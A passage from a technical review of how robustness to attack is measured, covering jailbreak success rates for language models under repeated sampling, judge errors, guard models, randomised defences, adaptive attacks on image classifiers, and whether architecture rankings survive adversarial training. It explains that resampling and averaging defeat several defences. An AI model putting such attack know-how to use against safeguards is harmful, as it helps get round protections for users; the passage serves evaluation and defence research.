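Neither the log-normal nor the Beta distribution fits every set of success rates. *Depth, Not Breadth* reports that a single Beta distribution could not fit the rates in its experiments, because some requests broke on nearly every attempt and a long tail broke rarely. A log-normal distribution also has one peak, so it would presumably have failed on the same data. For a tenfold extrapolation, a tester can reasonably use the Beta model, which needs much less data. For a hundredfold extrapolation, the Beta model will probably overstate the tested model's robustness, unless many of the requests are truly unbreakable. With both judges in agreement, 43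 of the 400 requests never broke Qwen2.5-7B in 10,000 versions, and those runs don't show whether they ever would.

### The late speed-up

Some curves eventually fall faster than any power law. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, propose this formula for the failure rate after k attempts:

1 − ASR@k ≈ C·k^(−b)·e^(−ck)

The constant c is zero if some requests are arbitrarily close to perfectly safe. It is positive if even the safest request has some minimum chance of a harmful response, in which case the failure rate eventually falls exponentially. They report that strong attacks on weak models produce this pattern. Under attack, the curve for Llama 3.2 3B bent away from a power law, while the curve for a stronger OpenAI model stayed close to a power law.

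Biroli attributes the speed-up to the limited number of requests, because the hardest request in any finite set eventually determines the curve. To check this, Biroli drew random subsets of the 400 requests. Each subset followed the predicted curve until its hardest request began to dominate, which happened later in larger subsets. Adding requests should not have delayed the speed-up if it were a property of the model.

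The judge's errors can produce the same effect. With Granite's labels, the speed-up on Qwen2.5-3B began at around 100 versions. On the 20 hardest requests, Biroli's audit included 97 responses that only Granite had flagged, and 2 of them were harmful. Granite wrongly flagged about 1.4% of the responses to those requests, so no request could appear to have a success rate much below 1.4%. With HarmBench's labels, the hardest requests had still not broken after 10,000 versions.

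The subset test is convincing for random noise, but it doesn't settle which explanation applies to the attacks that Halder and colleagues used. Their attempts are repeated responses to the same prompt, so k corresponds to M, while Biroli's speed-up appears as N grows. Their attacks also search for effective prompts, and Biroli excludes such attacks from the barrier model. Repeating the subset test with those attacks would settle the question. An undefended model might have no very hard requests, in which case the exponential decline would be real and would remain however many requests the tester added.

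### Sampling several responses in an evaluation

Many published evaluations of optimised attacks sample a single response to the final prompt, usually at temperature zero. To measure what this leaves out, Beyer and colleagues ran five attacks on four open models with 100 HarmBench requests, saved the prompts from every stage of each attack, and sampled many responses to each prompt.

With GCG and one response per request, the success rate was 25% against Gemma 3 1B and 32% against Llama 3.1 8B, so Gemma looked more robust. With 50 responses, the rates were 73% and 65%, and the order reversed. The extra responses add relatively little computation, since one step of GCG takes as much as about 92 responses.

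Some of the additional successes were the judge's mistakes. Two people checked 400 responses that the judge had called harmful. They agreed with the judge on 59% of those from single-response tests, and on 54% of those that were the only harmful response in their batch. After a correction for these errors, GCG's rates with 50 responses fell only to 70% and 62%, and the reversal remained. The correction works best if the judge's errors are spread evenly. Biroli's audit found errors concentrated on particular requests, so the judge could make the same mistake on all 50 responses to a request.

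The choice of judge matters even more when the tester repeats requests unchanged. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, repetition appeared to succeed on 100% of requests when the judge only looked for refusal phrases, on 50% with a stricter judge, and on 42% in an informal manual review.

Responses to the same prompt can vary even at temperature zero. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) reran the same prompts at this setting and found that only 12% to 58% of responses were identical. The server processes prompts in batches, and a different batch changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers. The resulting rounding differences can change one token, and the rest of the response then diverges. The verdict changed in 1.0% to 4.3% of cases, but changes in opposite directions nearly cancelled out in the totals.

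Evaluations also differ in how they combine repeated responses to a prompt. Some count any success, because an attacker needs only one. *The Great Pretender* (2026) instead measures whether a prompt keeps working over repeated evaluations, to exclude prompts that worked once by luck. If a prompt has q = 0.5, at least one of ten responses succeeds 99.9% of the time, but all ten succeed only 0.1% of the time. The first figure is useful for judging the risk from a persistent attacker, and the second for judging the reliability of a particular prompt.

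Measures of consistency show how often a model's responses to the same request agree, which is different from how often they are harmful. Larsen gave each request a stability score, the share of its 20 responses that received the most common label, and called a request unstable if the score was below 0.8. A request that the model refuses 19 times out of 20 scores 0.95 and counts as stable. If the remaining response is harmful and the true probability of a harmful response, θ, is 5%, an attacker with 100 attempts would have a 99.4% chance of succeeding at least once.

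*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) compared 3 responses per prompt with 100, on 90 prompts and four chat models, without adding an attack. Every model had fewer prompts with no failures after 100 responses than after 3. Some of that drop is unavoidable, because a prompt with a 5% failure rate has a 14% chance of failing at least once in 3 responses and a 99% chance in 100. The estimated failure rates settled after about 20 to 50 responses per prompt.

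Broadwater's comparisons changed with the definition of failure. At temperature zero, Google's Gemma 3N gave harmful responses 4 times as often as OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B. The ratio rose to 11 when failures to refuse also counted, and fell to 2.5 when gibberish counted as well. Under this broadest definition, GPT-OSS's failure rate fell from about 8% to 3% as the temperature rose from 0 to 0.8. This conflicts with the barrier model's prediction, but most of the failures at temperature zero were gibberish, which the model does not cover.

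### Fewer refusals, but not more harmful answers

Beyer and colleagues also examined how responses change as an attack improves its prompt. Their judge scored harmfulness from 0 to 1, and the scores formed three rough groups: refusals below 0.1, incomplete or irrelevant answers between about 0.3 and 0.5, and harmful answers above 0.5. As GCG progressed, refusals became less common. But the share of non-refusals that were harmful barely changed, except on a version of Llama 2 7B with additional safety training.

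The success probability of a single response is the product of these two parts:

q = P(no refusal) × P(harmful, given no refusal)

Suppose the model initially refuses 80% of the time, and 40% of its other responses are harmful. Then q is 0.2 × 0.4, or 8%. If the attack reduces refusals to 20%, q rises to 32%. Eliminating refusals entirely would raise q only to 40%. But ten responses to the prompt with 20% refusals would include at least one harmful response 98% of the time, so sampling adds a lot to an attack that has already eliminated most refusals.

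A variant of GCG that rewards harmful answers directly produced almost the same curves as standard GCG, which only rewards the model for starting to comply. This held even when the variant used the same judge as the final evaluation. One might expect the pattern from standard GCG's objective, but Beyer and colleagues do not know why the variant shows it too.

Several attacks hardly improved their prompts. When the researchers sampled 50 responses to the prompt from each stage of the search, only GCG and, to a lesser extent, an attack called PAIR consistently did better than with their first prompt. Much of the other attacks' apparent gain from a longer search may therefore have come from sampling more responses.

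An undefended language model refuses few harmful requests, so an attack that works by suppressing refusals has little effect. Most of the remaining variation would then come from whether the answer is complete and relevant. That depends on the model's ability as well as its robustness, so a weak model that answers every harmful request badly could score as safer than a capable one that sometimes refuses.

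## How defences change the distribution of attack outcomes

A defence lowers the attack success rate by changing θ, the probability that an attempt succeeds, on individual inputs, and very different changes can produce the same average. Suppose that two undefended models, A and B, both have a θ of 0.8 on half of the inputs and 0.2 on the other half. A developer applies the same defence to both. In model A, every θ falls to a tenth of its old value. In model B, θ falls to zero on 90% of the inputs in each half and stays the same on the rest.

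| Attempts per input | Either model, undefended | Model A, defended | Model B, defended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 95% | 37% | 9% |
| 100 | 100% | 93% | 10% |

The defended models look the same after one attempt, but a persistent attacker eventually breaks nearly all of model A's inputs and only a tenth of model B's. An estimator that uses only outcomes recorded before the defence must give both the same forecast, which will be wrong for at least one of them.

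A defence can also add randomness of its own, so that an input that always gave the same result now gives different ones. Or it can leave the errors in place but make them harder for a particular attack to find.

A proportional cut like model A's is probably unusual. Many chat systems use a guard, a separate model that screens prompts or responses and leaves the chat model unchanged. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) approximates the success probability as the chance that an attack works on the chat model, times the chance that the guard then accepts it. All success rates therefore fall by the same factor only if the guard accepts the same share of every attack, and unequal shares can change the order of the attacks. For example, if one attack works 60% of the time and passes the guard 10% of the time, while another works 40% of the time and passes it half the time,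 their success rates become 6% and 20%, which reverses their order. The ranking of inputs can also change, since a guard may detect some requests however the attacker words them and miss others.

*AlcaTRAz* (2026), which presents a defence against jailbreaks, reports results that look more like model B's. A judge scored 849,321 responses from 33 language models on a scale up to 10, once without the defence and once with it. The most common score fell from 10 to 2, but the distribution kept two peaks, and with the defence 26.9% of responses still scored between 8 and 10. These figures pool 23 test conditions, so the high scores could come from particular requests, attacks or models.

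### Adversarial training under noise and under attack

The noise measurements on a ResNet-18 in the opening section came from *PRBench*, for which Zhang and colleagues trained 229 image classifiers with ten architectures on seven datasets. *PRBench* compares training methods on failure probability and worst-case robustness. The table gives results, in per cent, for three versions of the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Noise training adds a random perturbation to each training image, and the noise size is the largest change to any pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1.

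| Training | Clean accuracy | Correct under noise of 0.03 | Correct under noise of 0.1 | Robust accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.85 | 97.64 | 61.65 | 0.00 |
| Uniform noise | 94.17 | 99.12 | 82.32 | 0.00 |
| PGD adversarial training | 83.83 | 99.63 | 96.59 | 46.34 |

Adversarial training improves both the failure probability and worst-case robustness, and it protects against noise better than training on noise does. This also held for Gaussian and Laplace noise, even compared with networks trained on exactly those kinds. Noise training improves only the failure probability. It gives less worst-case robustness than adversarial training, but no less than standard training, which gives none. Across the benchmark's datasets and architectures, the methods that train on random perturbations left robust accuracy under AutoAttack near zero.

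Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that adversarial training improves robustness to noise "for free" depends on which images are counted. The two noise columns count only images that the network classifies correctly without noise, and the adversarially trained network misclassifies many more images without noise than the others do. If those images count as failures, it correctly classifies about 84% of all test images under noise of 0.03, compared with 93% for either of the other networks. Under noise of 0.1 it does better than both, with 81% against 78% for noise training and 58% for standard training.

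*PRBench* also reports how unevenly the failures are spread across images. The next table gives the percentage of correctly classified images for which more than a given share of noise draws of size 0.03 cause an error.

| Training | More than 1% of draws | More than 5% | More than 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.18 | 6.52 | 4.96 |
| Uniform noise | 5.10 | 2.98 | 2.22 |
| PGD adversarial training | 1.99 | 1.27 | 0.95 |

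A proportional cut in every image's failure probability cannot explain the last row. Before adversarial training, 4.96% of images had a failure probability above 10%, so the cut would have to be more than tenfold to leave only 1.99% of images above 1%. No image could then remain above 10%, yet 0.95% did. Instead, adversarial training reduced the number of images above each threshold by a factor of about five, close to what happened in model B. Part of this reduction may again come from the denominator, because some fragile images have probably become plain errors and dropped out of the count.

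*Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026) presents a form of adversarial training designed to reduce the failure probability. A random process generates perturbations that are small and likely to cause errors. The network then trains on them with weights proportional to e^(−βf), where f is the loss, so the most damaging perturbations count for less. The paper proves a lower bound on the share of correct answers under noise and derives the method from it. The table compares the method with other training methods for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, in per cent. MART is a variant of adversarial training that gives extra weight to misclassified images.

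| Training | Clean accuracy | Correct under noise of 0.1 | Correct under noise of 0.2 | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.75 | 49.82 | 16.36 | 0.00 |
| FGSM | 87.16 | 88.88 | 59.91 | 0.01 |
| PGD | 82.00 | 95.26 | 77.03 | 45.80 |
| MART | 78.56 | 94.26 | 78.29 | 51.30 |
| Probabilistic | 82.44 | 95.53 | 80.62 | 32.53 |

Compared with PGD training, the new method gains 0.3 points under the weaker noise and 3.6 under the stronger, but loses 13 points under attack. These differences seem to come from how the method generates perturbations rather than how it weights them. At the paper's example β of 0.001, a perturbation with a loss of 10 still gets 99% of the weight of one with zero loss. Removing the weights changed the noise results by less than a point and left accuracy under PGD at 32.15%.

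The FGSM row shows that random sampling can be a misleading way to judge a defence. Training on single-step attacks cut the failure probability under noise of 0.1 from 50% to 11%, but PGD still succeeded on almost every image. The seven training methods that gave substantial accuracy under PGD ranked in nearly the reverse order under noise of 0.1. MART was best under PGD and worst under noise, and the probabilistic method was the opposite. The differences under noise were only about a percentage point, so part of that ranking may be due to chance.

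### A language model before and after instruction tuning

There are few measurements of how a defence changes θ for language models. The closest are in *Escaping Alignment*, where Biroli fitted the barrier model to Qwen2.5-7B before and after instruction tuning, the training that turns a base model into a chat model that refuses harmful requests. A request's total barrier is E = −log θ. Instruction tuning raised the mean of E from 0.72 to 4.40 and its standard deviation from 0.32 to 1.76.

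When the means are converted back to probabilities, a typical request succeeded on 49% of attempts against the base model and 1.2% against the tuned one. Requests within one standard deviation of the mean had a θ between 35% and 67% before tuning, a twofold range, and between 0.2% and 7% after tuning, a more than thirtyfold range.

If tuning had reduced every θ by the same factor, it would have added a constant to every E and left the standard deviation at 0.32. With that standard deviation and a mean of 4.40, just over 1% of first attempts would succeed, and about one request in 5,000 would survive 1,000 attempts. With the fitted standard deviation of 1.76, roughly 5% of first attempts would succeed, but about 7% of requests would survive 1,000 attempts. Biroli likewise concludes, for defenders, that a wide spread of barriers makes a model weaker against a few attempts and stronger against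 many.

Tuning also changed how much an attacker gains from altering a prompt. In the base model's fit, altered versions of a typical request mostly had success probabilities between 45% and 57%. In the tuned model's fit, the best possible version of a typical request would succeed on 12% of responses, and most versions would almost never succeed. A tester who found that rewording made little difference to the base model would have been wrong to assume the same of the tuned model.

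Biroli attacked both versions with the same level of random noise, 0.038, so different attack settings do not explain the change. But the base model received only one of the smaller grids, with 800 responses per request instead of 30,000. The attack's success rate on the base model was also far above the 1% to 5% at which Biroli aimed to compare models.

The high success rate probably explains some of the narrow spread. E cannot fall below zero, so when an attack works half the time, requests have little room to be much easier than average. Success rate and spread were closely linked in Biroli's tests on the smaller Qwen2.5-3B chat model. As the noise level rose from 0.024 to 0.076, the mean of E fell from 6.77 to 3.18 and its standard deviation from 1.60 to 0.55, with no change to the model. The wide spread after tuning may therefore be what most models show when an attack rarely succeeds.

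The choice of judge also affects the results. The figures for both versions rely on Granite Guardian, the judge that flagged many harmless responses in Biroli's audit. When both judges had to flag a response for it to count, the tuned model's mean rose to 6.74 and its standard deviation to 2.25. Biroli reports no such check for the base model.

One pair of base and chat models is enough to show that a distribution fitted before tuning can be badly wrong afterwards, in its spread as well as its average. It would take several pairs, compared request by request, to tell whether base models with higher barriers tend to become chat models with higher barriers, and whether the requests that were hardest before tuning are still the hardest. Instruction tuning is also not purely a defence, since it teaches a model to answer questions as well as to refuse them.

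### Defences that add randomness

Some defences change the input at random before the model sees it. Randomised smoothing classifies noisy copies of an image and returns the most common label. Purification adds noise to the image, then uses a generative model to remove it and to try to remove the attacker's changes too. SmoothLLM, one of the defences in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, applies random changes to copies of a prompt.

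An image classifier without a randomised defence gives the same answer every time to the same altered image, but randomisation can make the answer vary, so an attacker can resubmit the image in the hope that the classifier gets it wrong. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) calls this the "nag factor". If the defended model classifies an image correctly on 99% of submissions, the chance that it makes no errors in a hundred submissions is only 37%.

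The proposed remedy is to fix the random seed, so that the defence uses the same noise for every prediction. The average accuracy on a single submission stays the same, but repeating the submission no longer helps the attacker. In a test on unattacked CIFAR-10 images, using 100,000 noisy copies of each, the accuracy of randomised smoothing fell below that of the fixed version as the number of submissions grew. This happened even when each prediction was a vote over 100 copies, the number used in the original method.

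In the variance decomposition, a randomised defence moves some of the variance from Var(θ) to E[θ(1 − θ)]. If a tester ran the same saved adversarial images repeatedly, the results would vary between runs only after the defence was added. This variation comes from the defence and doesn't show how the underlying model behaves. It shrinks if the defence takes a majority vote over more draws. For example, if a single draw gives the right answer 60% of the time on one image and 40% of the time on another, a vote over 101 draws is right about 98% of the time on the first image and 2% on the second.

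*Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) describes the same effect for purification and warns that robustness estimates based on a single draw per image have high variance. It recommends saving the adversarial images and retesting them with many fresh draws. Retesting images from an earlier attack this way gave substantially higher robust accuracy than originally reported, probably because an attack that checks its progress repeatedly will sometimes record a success that depended on one unlucky draw for the defence.

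Randomness can bias results in the other direction by weakening the attack. Lucas and colleagues tested DiffPure, a purification defence, against a strong version of PGD. Robust accuracy was 67% when the defence always used the same noise pattern, 83% when it alternated between two patterns, and 88% when the noise was fully random. They infer that most of the protection comes from the purification, not the randomness. The 21-point gain from full randomness is harder to interpret. Part of it may be real, since a change that works with several noise patterns is harder to find than one that works with a single pattern. But the attack also has to follow a gradient that shifts from one step to the next, and if it averages over too few noise patterns it will miss errors that exist. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites later evaluations that found the robustness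 of such defences had been overestimated, and notes that researchers still disagree about how to treat randomness when measuring robustness.

The usual remedy is expectation over transformation, which computes the gradient several times at each step with fresh randomness and follows the average. Carlini and colleagues recommend it for every randomised defence. They also suggest fixing the randomness to one value and checking that the attack then succeeds. If it still fails, the attack is probably faulty. Once it succeeds, the tester can restore the randomness gradually and watch the success rate fall.

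Averaging is just as necessary for gradient-free attacks. Earlier sections recommended Square Attack as a safeguard against gradient masking, but Carlini and colleagues observed in 2019 that randomised models were the most common kind to defeat gradient-free attacks. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) reports that Square Attack, when it averaged the outputs of repeated queries, reached a success rate of almost 80% against one earlier randomised defence and 70% against two others.

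### Errors that remain but are harder to find

*Random Logit Scaling* proposes its own defence, which multiplies all of a classifier's outputs by the same random positive number. It resisted the averaged attack better than the earlier defences did. But the scaling never changes which class has the highest output, so it cannot remove any errors. It only hides the small changes in confidence that guide a black-box attacker. θ falls on many images when measured with Square Attack, but an attacker with access to the model's parameters can ignore the scaling.

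*PRBench* contains what looks like a similar case. One of its training methods draws several random perturbations of each image and concentrates on those with the highest loss. The resulting ResNet-18 had an accuracy of 33.45% under twenty steps of PGD, but 0.0% under twenty steps of an attack with the Carlini–Wagner loss. The PGD result alone would suggest some robustness.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, attacked a defence that hides errors in two ways. It adds random noise to copies of an image at several resolutions, and it combines predictions from several layers of the network using a rule called CrossMax. They plotted the loss around an image and found many spikes, but the surface became much smoother once they fixed the randomness. The table shows robust accuracy on 100 test images, in per cent,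 as they improved the attack. Each row after the second adds a change to the attack in the row above.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack, as in the original evaluation | 61.8 | 47.9 |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0 | 34.6 |
| Attack a copy that averages the layers instead of using CrossMax | 32.6 | 22.2 |
| Average the gradient over the defence's randomness | 27.5 | 19.5 |
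| More averaging and a different loss | 11.3 | 13.8 |

Each figure is a mean over ten runs. The AutoAttack result on CIFAR-10 was about 50 points too high, yet its standard deviation was only 2.3 points. Runs can agree this closely when a defence misleads the attack in the same way each time. An estimate of θ from repeated AutoAttack runs would have been wrong for the same reason, and extrapolating it to more attempts would not have revealed the better attack.

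An additional test could have exposed the problem without a new attack. The evaluators retrained the network's last layer so that every image was certain to have an adversarial example nearby, then ran the original attack on the retrained network. The attack found one only 60% of the time, so its failures on the real defence could not count as evidence of robustness.

### Attacks adapted to the defence

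Carlini and colleagues hold that an evaluation has very limited value unless the attacker knows the defence and designs the attack around it. Existing attacks, even the strongest, have settings that suit existing models and may fail on a new defence for trivial reasons. They list several warning signs of gradient masking:

- a single-step attack succeeds more often than one with many steps;
- a gradient-free attack succeeds more often than one that uses gradients;
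- random noise finds errors that the main attack missed;
- the success rate falls when the attacker may make larger changes.

They recommend making these comparisons image by image, because two attacks with equal totals may have broken different images.

Forecasting aside, the undefended model can help test the defended one. Attacks on the undefended model usually work well, and the adversarial examples they produce often fool the defended model too, so Carlini and colleagues suggest using it as a source of examples when the defended model's gradients are unreliable. They also suggest removing the defence's components and repeating the attack. If the attack still fails, some part of the system that was never meant to provide security is probably obstructing it.

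Adapted attacks can contain mistakes of their own. The attack in the first version of the report on the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" defence had a bug that allowed changes up to ten times larger than the threat model permitted, and one of the defence's creators found it. The corrected version recommends saving the final adversarial images and checking them with a separate program.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) criticises the common practice of testing new language model defences on fixed collections of jailbreak prompts that worked against earlier models, without adapting the prompts to the defence. A defence can block every prompt in such a collection and still leave θ high for prompts that an attacker writes after studying the defence.

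## Whether rankings of undefended models hold after adversarial training

A developer who compares undefended models usually wants to know which will be the most robust after adversarial training. The training should lower attack success on all of them, but it may also change their order. The most direct evidence comes from two studies of the same image classifier designs, although both measure average accuracy under attack rather than its variability. Jung, Lukasik and Keuper (2023), in *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness*, attacked 6,466 designs after ordinary training. Wu, Liu and colleagues adversarially trained the same designs for *Robust NAS under adversarial training*, which took the 107,000 GPU hours mentioned in the opening section. "NAS" stands for neural architecture search, the automated search for good network designs.

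### Spearman's rank correlation

Wu and colleagues compare the two orders with Spearman's rank correlation, ρ. The tester ranks the models by their undefended scores, then ranks them again by their scores after the defence. If d is the difference between a model's two ranks, n is the number of models and there are no ties, then:

ρ = 1 − 6·Σd²/(n(n² − 1))

Spearman's ρ is 1 if the two orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and close to 0 if they are unrelated. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 before the defence and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 after it. Four models moved by one place, so Σd² is 4 and ρ is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8. A developer who picked the best undefended model would end up with the second-best defended one.

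Because ρ depends only on the models' order, it doesn't measure how much they differ in accuracy. It also gives mistakes at the bottom of the ranking the same weight as mistakes at the top, where the developer will choose a model.

### The same designs with and without the defence

The 6,466 networks share an outer structure and differ in the cell, a small block that each network repeats many times. A cell has six connections, each of which is a 3×3 convolution, a 1×1 convolution, average pooling, a copy of its input, or nothing. This gives 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations, but many are equivalent, leaving 6,466 distinct networks.

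Jung and colleagues attacked one normally trained network per architecture on each of three datasets. Wu and colleagues adversarially trained each architecture on the same datasets with three random seeds, using seven steps of PGD with a limit of 8/255, and tested the trained networks with 20 steps. The defended and undefended networks share an architecture but not weights, so the comparison is between architectures rather than individual trained networks. The table gives ρ between the undefended scores and the scores after adversarial training on CIFAR-10, with a limit of 8/255 for all attacks.

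| Undefended score | Clean accuracy after training | FGSM accuracy after training | PGD accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 0.977 | 0.974 | 0.970 |
| Accuracy under FGSM | 0.898 | 0.931 | 0.937 |
| Accuracy under PGD | 0.313 | 0.371 | 0.382 |

If the scores followed a joint normal distribution, two randomly chosen designs would keep their order about 63% of the time at a correlation of 0.382, 89% at 0.937 and 93% at 0.970, compared with 50% for guessing. Undefended accuracy under PGD is thus the worst predictor of accuracy under PGD after the defence, although it looks like the most relevant score, and the best predictor involves no attack.

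### When almost no accuracy is left

The likely explanation is that PGD with a limit of 8/255 leaves normally trained networks with almost no accuracy to rank. Feng, Ou and colleagues (2025) make this argument in *Zero-Cost Proxy for Adversarial Robustness Evaluation*, where they consider the data of Jung and colleagues uninformative for strong attacks. If a network classifies only ten of 10,000 test images correctly under attack, a different sample of images would typically change that count by about three. Networks whose counts differ by only a few images would then rank in nearly random order.

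Very weak networks can also distort the ranking. If all six connections in the cell are missing, no information about the image gets through, so the network gives every image the same label. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 10% with or without an attack, so it ranks above an accurate network whose accuracy falls to zero under PGD.

Other correlations fit this explanation. Among the undefended networks, accuracy under PGD correlates at only 0.322 with clean accuracy and 0.487 with accuracy under FGSM. After adversarial training, the best design has 48.2% accuracy under PGD, and accuracy under PGD correlates at 0.985 with clean accuracy.

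Rankings of undefended models under strong attacks do not even carry over between image collections. Jung and colleagues found a positive correlation between three collections for FGSM, but for the other attacks it was close to zero or negative. Wu and colleagues found a high correlation between the same collections after adversarial training. Random error would explain the correlations near zero, but the negative ones suggest that something systematic also changes between collections.

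Saturation cannot be the full explanation, because the undefended scores also disagree when plenty of accuracy remains. The next table gives accuracies, in per cent, for undefended CIFAR-10 networks under much smaller image changes of up to 1/255. The first row gives the highest accuracy any design reached in each column. The other rows give the average result of local search, which repeatedly makes small changes to a design and keeps those that improve it. APGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size.

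| Design | Clean | FGSM | PGD | APGD | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best in each column | 94.68 | 69.24 | 58.85 | 54.02 | 73.61 |
| Found by searching on clean accuracy | 94.65 | 63.95 | 41.17 | 18.74 | 69.59 |
| Found by searching on FGSM accuracy | 93.86 | 69.10 | 48.27 | 23.18 | 69.47 |

Searching on clean accuracy finds designs with nearly the highest clean accuracy possible, but their accuracy under APGD is only 18.74%, while another design reaches 54.02%. The undefended networks clearly differ in how well they resist a strong attack, and neither clean accuracy nor accuracy under FGSM identifies the best ones.

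It is unclear whether those designs would also be the most robust after adversarial training. The published correlations with defended accuracy use only undefended scores at 8/255. Repeating the calculation with undefended PGD scores at 1/255 would be a good test of the saturation explanation, which predicts a correlation well above 0.382. Both sets of results are public, so this would require no new training.

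### How much the weakest designs contribute

A ranking can have a high ρ mostly because it separates good designs from bad ones. If it sorts a large number of designs correctly into k equal bands but is random within each band, its expected ρ is 1 − 1/k², which is 0.9375 for four bands and 0.972 for six. The observed correlation of 0.937 could therefore arise even if undefended FGSM accuracy only placed each design in the correct quarter, and the 0.970 even if clean accuracy only placed each design in the correct sixth, a group of more than 1,000 designs.

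The real rankings are probably better than that within each band, but the collection includes many designs that nobody would choose. After adversarial training, the best design with four of its six connections missing had 53.2% clean accuracy and 31.9% accuracy under PGD. The best design with no missing connections had 79.5% and 48.3%, so almost any sensible score would rank these two correctly.

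Wu and colleagues observed that, after adversarial training, the rankings by clean and robust accuracy agreed well among the lower-ranked designs but differed near the top. The ten most robust designs also differed noticeably between the defended and undefended benchmarks. The distribution of clean accuracy is more sharply peaked than that of robust accuracy, so many designs are almost tied on clean accuracy.

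Misranking the best designs lowers accuracy only slightly here. Wu and colleagues ran search methods that could look up the scores of 150 designs. When local search used accuracy under PGD, the design it chose had an average accuracy of 48.1% under PGD, and the highest possible value was 48.2%. When it used clean accuracy, the average under PGD was 47.8%. Picking the design with the highest clean accuracy from 150 random ones gave 47.0%. The clean accuracies in these searches came from adversarially trained networks, but the clean accuracies of undefended networks put the designs in almost the same order.

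Undefended attack results may still add something to clean accuracy. Partial correlation measures how closely two rankings agree once the part that a third ranking predicts has been removed from both. From the published figures, the partial correlation between undefended FGSM accuracy and defended PGD accuracy, with undefended clean accuracy held fixed, is:

(0.937 − 0.970 × 0.891) / √((1 − 0.970²)(1 − 0.891²)) ≈ 0.66

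Here 0.891 is the correlation between the clean accuracy and FGSM accuracy of undefended models. The same calculation for undefended PGD accuracy gives 0.30. So if two designs have equal clean accuracy, the one that resists FGSM better before adversarial training will tend to resist PGD better after it.

FGSM accuracy seems to measure more than a design's general quality. If it measured only that, it should predict clean accuracy after adversarial training as well as it predicts robust accuracy, but the partial correlation with clean accuracy is only 0.28. This is the best evidence in the two benchmarks that attacks on undefended networks reveal something about robustness after a defence. However, the result is an average over all 6,466 designs and assumes that the ranks are related linearly, so it might not hold among the best designs.

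### Cheap predictors of robustness

Several research groups have tried to predict a design's robustness without training it. They calculate a score, known as a zero-cost proxy, from a network with random weights, usually on a single batch of images. The score describes only the design, so it can't distinguish between two trained copies of it.

Jung and colleagues tested two scores on untrained and trained networks. The first measures how fast the outputs change as the pixels change, which is close to the gradient norm that CLEVER uses. The second measures the curvature of the loss around an image. Both scores correlated well with undefended accuracy under FGSM and other attacks with small limits, but not under stronger attacks with larger limits. This is plausible, because slope and curvature at an image describe only its immediate surroundings.

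Lukasik, Moeller and Keuper (2023), in *An Evaluation of Zero-Cost Proxies*, combined 15 scores using a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. They trained it on 80% of the 6,466 designs and tested it on the rest. The table gives R² for undefended CIFAR-10 networks with a limit of 1/255. R² is the share of the variation between designs that the predictions explain, and a negative value means that predicting the average for every design would have been more accurate.

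| Predicted accuracy | All 15 scores | Most important score alone |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.97 | 0.84 |
| FGSM | 0.88 | 0.41 |
| Square Attack | 0.75 | 0.16 |
| APGD | 0.66 | 0.002 |
| PGD | 0.65 | −0.31 |

One score is nearly enough to predict clean accuracy, but predicting robustness takes many scores and is less accurate. The combined method also takes more compute than it seems to, because the random forest was fitted to results from about 5,200 networks that others had already trained and attacked. All of the predicted accuracies are for undefended networks, so the results don't show whether the scores predict robustness after a defence.

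Wu and colleagues tested training-free methods against adversarially trained networks. Three of the methods chose designs that were 47.1% or 47.2% accurate under PGD, about the same as the best of 150 random designs, and a fourth chose a design that was only 37.9% accurate. They also examined scores from the neural tangent kernel, which describes how a training step on one image changes the network's output on another. Scores calculated on attacked images correlated more strongly with robustness after adversarial training than scores calculated on clean images.

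*Generalizable Lightweight Proxy for Robust NAS against Diverse Perturbations* (Ha, Kim and Hwang, 2023) introduces CRoZe, a proxy that also uses attacked images. CRoZe copies an untrained network and shifts the copy's weights in the direction that raises the loss. It then uses the copy to attack a batch of images with FGSM. After one training step, it compares the original network on clean images with the copy on attacked ones. A design scores highly if the two networks have similar internal features, weights and gradients.

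Feng and colleagues avoid generating attacked images by combining a neural tangent kernel score with the curvature of the loss. They scored 1,000 random designs from a larger search space in 0.017 GPU days and adversarially trained the best one. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 49.97%, compared with 48.14% for the design chosen by CRoZe. The design from P-DARTS, an older method that searches only for clean accuracy, reached 48.52%. Designs from four methods that search specifically for robustness reached 43.91% to 48.59%. The table has one design per method, and some figures come from other papers, so differences of a point or two may not be meaningful. But the results are consistent with the larger benchmark's finding that searching for clean accuracy works surprisingly well.

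The theory behind Feng and colleagues' score is harder to reconcile with that benchmark. They report that their kernel term correlates positively with clean accuracy and negatively with accuracy under attack. Among Wu and colleagues' adversarially trained networks, these two accuracies have a rank correlation of 0.985. If a quantity has a positive rank correlation with one and a negative rank correlation with the other, at least one of those correlations must be weaker than about 0.09. The pattern Feng and colleagues report must therefore be very weak among these networks or come from a different set.

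### Language models of different sizes

The Pythia classifiers from earlier sections provide the closest evidence for language models. In the first version of their study, *Exploring Scaling Trends in LLM Robustness* (2024), Howe, Zajac and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI found that larger undefended models tended to be more robust, but the relation was weak and noisy. It was much clearer after adversarial training. Larger models became robust in fewer rounds and appeared to end up more robust.

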